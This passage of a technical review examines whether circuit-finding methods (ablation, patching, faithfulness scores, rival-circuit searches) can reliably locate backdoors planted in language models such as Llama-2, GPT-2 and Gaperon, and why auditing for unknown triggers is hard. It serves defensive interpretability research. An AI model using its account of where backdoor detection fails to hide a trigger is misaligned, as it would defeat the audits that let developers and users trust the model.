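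The missing parts included backup heads. When the researchers removed all the "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers suspected that GPT-2 developed these backups because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Llama-2 still refused most triggered requests after Yu and colleagues removed 32 heads. Backup heads may have taken over, or other heads may have carried the signal all along. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after the removal would distinguish these explanations. A search of the intact model could easily miss backup heads.

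### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers tested the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. Making the replacements at every token position lowered the score.

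A circuit's score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt (200% and 75%) and then averaging gives 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

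The method used to disable a connection arguably helps define the task. The evidence comes from tiny transformers built directly from a known program, so the right circuit is known in advance. In one of them, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so it counts as part of the circuit only under the first method. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on these models because the answer key assumed zeros while the searches used values from other inputs. When the key matched and all three searched over connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

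This is also a problem for benchmarks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that some benchmarks compare a circuit with an answer key, while others, such as MIB (2025), give higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. Both approaches are based on the assumption that there is one right circuit, so a method can lose points for finding a different one that works.

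A circuit can be run "alone" either by replacing the rest of the model with averages, which leaves a lot of general information in place, or by setting the rest to zero, which does not. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) found that circuits from earlier patching methods performed poorly in isolation.

Removing a circuit is an easier test to pass than running it alone. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared several search methods and found that the model did badly without the circuit in every case, even when the circuit also did badly on its own. A model can therefore need a set of components that is far from sufficient for the behaviour.

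A control with random components can show that a circuit matters without showing what information it carries. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen3 model that was answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, with no sign that they carried the particular answer.

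The same could be true of some of the heads that Yu and colleagues set to zero.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In networks small enough to search exhaustively, many different circuits can explain the same behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each did this perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, so these results are hard to extrapolate to a language model.

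Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by repeating a search with a penalty for reusing connections. For the name-completion task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%.

They conclude that the task has no single mechanism, but their results also suggest that the circuits extend one small core in different ways. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections, roughly half as many as the two they found. In 20 repeated searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which would almost never happen by chance. The model got over 90% of the names right using only those 11 connections, and did little better than guessing without them.

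The core is not always necessary, though. Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced it to three connections, which lead from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. When they excluded these connections from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

The three connections alone produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

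The head in this tiny circuit, head 7 in layer 10, is one of the "negative name movers" in the 2022 circuit, and it normally suppresses the right name. Cut off from most of its inputs, it may suppress every name in the sentence, and the wrong name more strongly because it appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a different method from the full model. The same could happen with *SafeSeek*'s optimised backdoor circuit, which also has to work with the rest of the model switched off.

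Yavuz tested uniqueness on a smaller scale by trying all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. The questions took two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Copying the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba to the correct answer, Scar. This worked in 28 of 32 cases across three models, and copying the activations of random neurons never worked.

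In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern. In a backdoored model, the same heads could look replaceable on a prompt where the model is close to refusing and indispensable on another prompt.

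### Finding a circuit and editing it

A circuit could pass all four tests and still be a poor guide to where to edit the model. Hase and colleagues found that knowing where causal tracing had located a fact hardly helped predict which layer to edit. This can happen because tracing finds where the model's own information has a large effect, while an edit only has to add a strong enough signal somewhere before the answer. If a head in layer 10 adds 5 units of a refusal signal, an edit that subtracts 5 units in layer 15 cancels it without changing the head. An edit in layer 5 might also work if the intervening layers don't change the signal.

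A successful edit is weak evidence of where a backdoor is located. When attackers wrote a backdoor directly into GPT-2 XL, editing almost any layer from 15 to 35 worked.

### Heads may be the wrong unit

The tests also assume that the researcher has divided the model into sensible parts. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units, because a single head can respond to several features and some features may span several layers. Suppose two heads write

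$$a_1=\tfrac12\,t\,u+p\,v,\qquad a_2=\tfrac12\,t\,u+q\,w$$

where *t* is the strength of the trigger's signal and *u* is its direction. The other terms are unrelated: *p* might track punctuation along direction *v*, and *q* the topic along direction *w*. Removing the first head loses half the trigger's signal and all the information about punctuation. If the three directions are at right angles, removing *u* from the stream loses the whole signal and nothing else.

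A researcher who counts heads would report that two heads share the backdoor equally. Both would pass the minimality test, although much of their output is unrelated to the trigger. The loss of punctuation could also be mistaken for evidence that the backdoor reuses a normal circuit, when the backdoor and punctuation signals only share a head.

The French backdoor in Gaperon looked distributed when analysed by attention head but localised when analysed by features of the residual stream.

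### What the backdoor studies tested

None of the main backdoor studies ran all four tests.

| Study | Ran the circuit alone | Removed it | Searched for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | no, but added a vector built from 32 heads | yes, up to 32 heads | no |
| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | no, but restored components separately | in part, by corrupting the last position | no |
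| *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* | no | in part, the heads shared with ordinary French or German | no |
| *SafeSeek* | yes | yes, but removed a different set of neurons | no |
| Antoun and colleagues | no, but added single features | yes, up to ten features | no, but compared several autoencoders |

*SafeSeek* comes closest to finding a set of neurons that can produce the refusal on its own and whose removal stops it. But most of the neurons that can produce the refusal are not among those whose removal stops it, and neither set has passed both tests.

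The studies also don't report the strict completeness test, which removes the same parts from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. They don't show that every component in the circuit matters. *SafeSeek* penalises large circuits, which discourages including neurons that contribute nothing but doesn't rule them out. The Gaperon circuit study measured early heads individually, but didn't test whether each one matters once others are removed.

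A search for alternative circuits would be fairly easy to add to *SafeSeek*. The researchers could repeat their search with a penalty for reusing neurons from the first circuit, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did in GPT-2. If the second search found an equally small circuit with little overlap, the first could not be the backdoor's only location. A failed search would be some evidence for a single location, although the search could also fail because the penalty is too strong.

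Findings that pass fewer tests can still be useful. For example, removing sparse features stopped most of Gaperon's switches to French. This is good evidence that those features affect the switch, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

### Why a planted backdoor is still a good test

Researchers who study planted backdoors can reasonably reply to these doubts that most other behaviours are even harder to test. The Gaperon circuit study argues that a language switch is an ideal case because the trigger is known exactly and the output is harmless and easy to measure. A behaviour such as deception has no agreed set of inputs that turns it on and no single logit difference that measures it.

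A known trigger also allows closely matched comparisons. Zeng and colleagues also had a clean copy of the model, so they could separate the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoned weights. The name-completion task in GPT-2 has well-defined inputs and outputs too, but no copy of GPT-2 exists that differs only in lacking that ability.

Researchers can decide in advance which weights may change. *BadEngram* trained only a memory module, so the poisoned weights had to be there, and causal test results were consistent with this. A set of such models, each with the poisoned weights confined to a different part, would make a useful benchmark for methods of locating backdoors. The benchmark would show only whether a method finds the changed weights, though. The unchanged layers still help to recognise the trigger and produce the output, and several circuits might run through them.

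The Gaperon study argues that any triggered behaviour requires the model to detect the trigger, carry the signal forward and change the output. These steps are a sensible guide to what to look for, but they need not happen in separate components. The model would also need to gather much less information from a one-token trigger at the end of a prompt than from Gaperon's nine tokens.

### Known and unknown triggers

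These experiments are clean because the trigger is known, but that also limits what a defender can learn from them. Activation patching compares a run with the trigger to a run without it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only the second run, so they have no triggered activations to copy, no gap in the logit difference to recover and often no idea which output to measure. Ranking heads, training a probe on triggered prompts and picking out features that respond to the trigger also require knowing the trigger.

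Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{45}$ possible nine-token sequences. A shortlist would help only if it contained the trigger or something close to it. Even then, if a test for suspicious heads wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless phrases, an auditor who tried a million phrases would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms.

Some defences do not require knowing the trigger in advance. Jin and colleagues describe their method this way, but the similarity between heads that it relies on appears when the model is exposed to a trigger. The method could therefore help a company monitoring a model in use, where an attacker eventually supplies the trigger, but it is much less useful to an auditor deciding whether the model is safe to release. The defence by Lin and colleagues does not search for the backdoor, so it can weaken an unknown one without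 revealing where it was. Microsoft's scanner comes closer to a real search, but it relies on memorised text and makes its final decision from the model's behaviour, not by recognising a backdoor circuit.

A fair test of circuit methods would be blind. One team would plant backdoors in some models, train others on similar harmless data, and hand them all over without the triggers or the outputs. A second team would identify the backdoored models using only what it found inside them. The triggers should include meanings and writing styles as well as fixed phrases, because a method that looks for a few unusual tokens could do well on fixed phrases and miss the rest.
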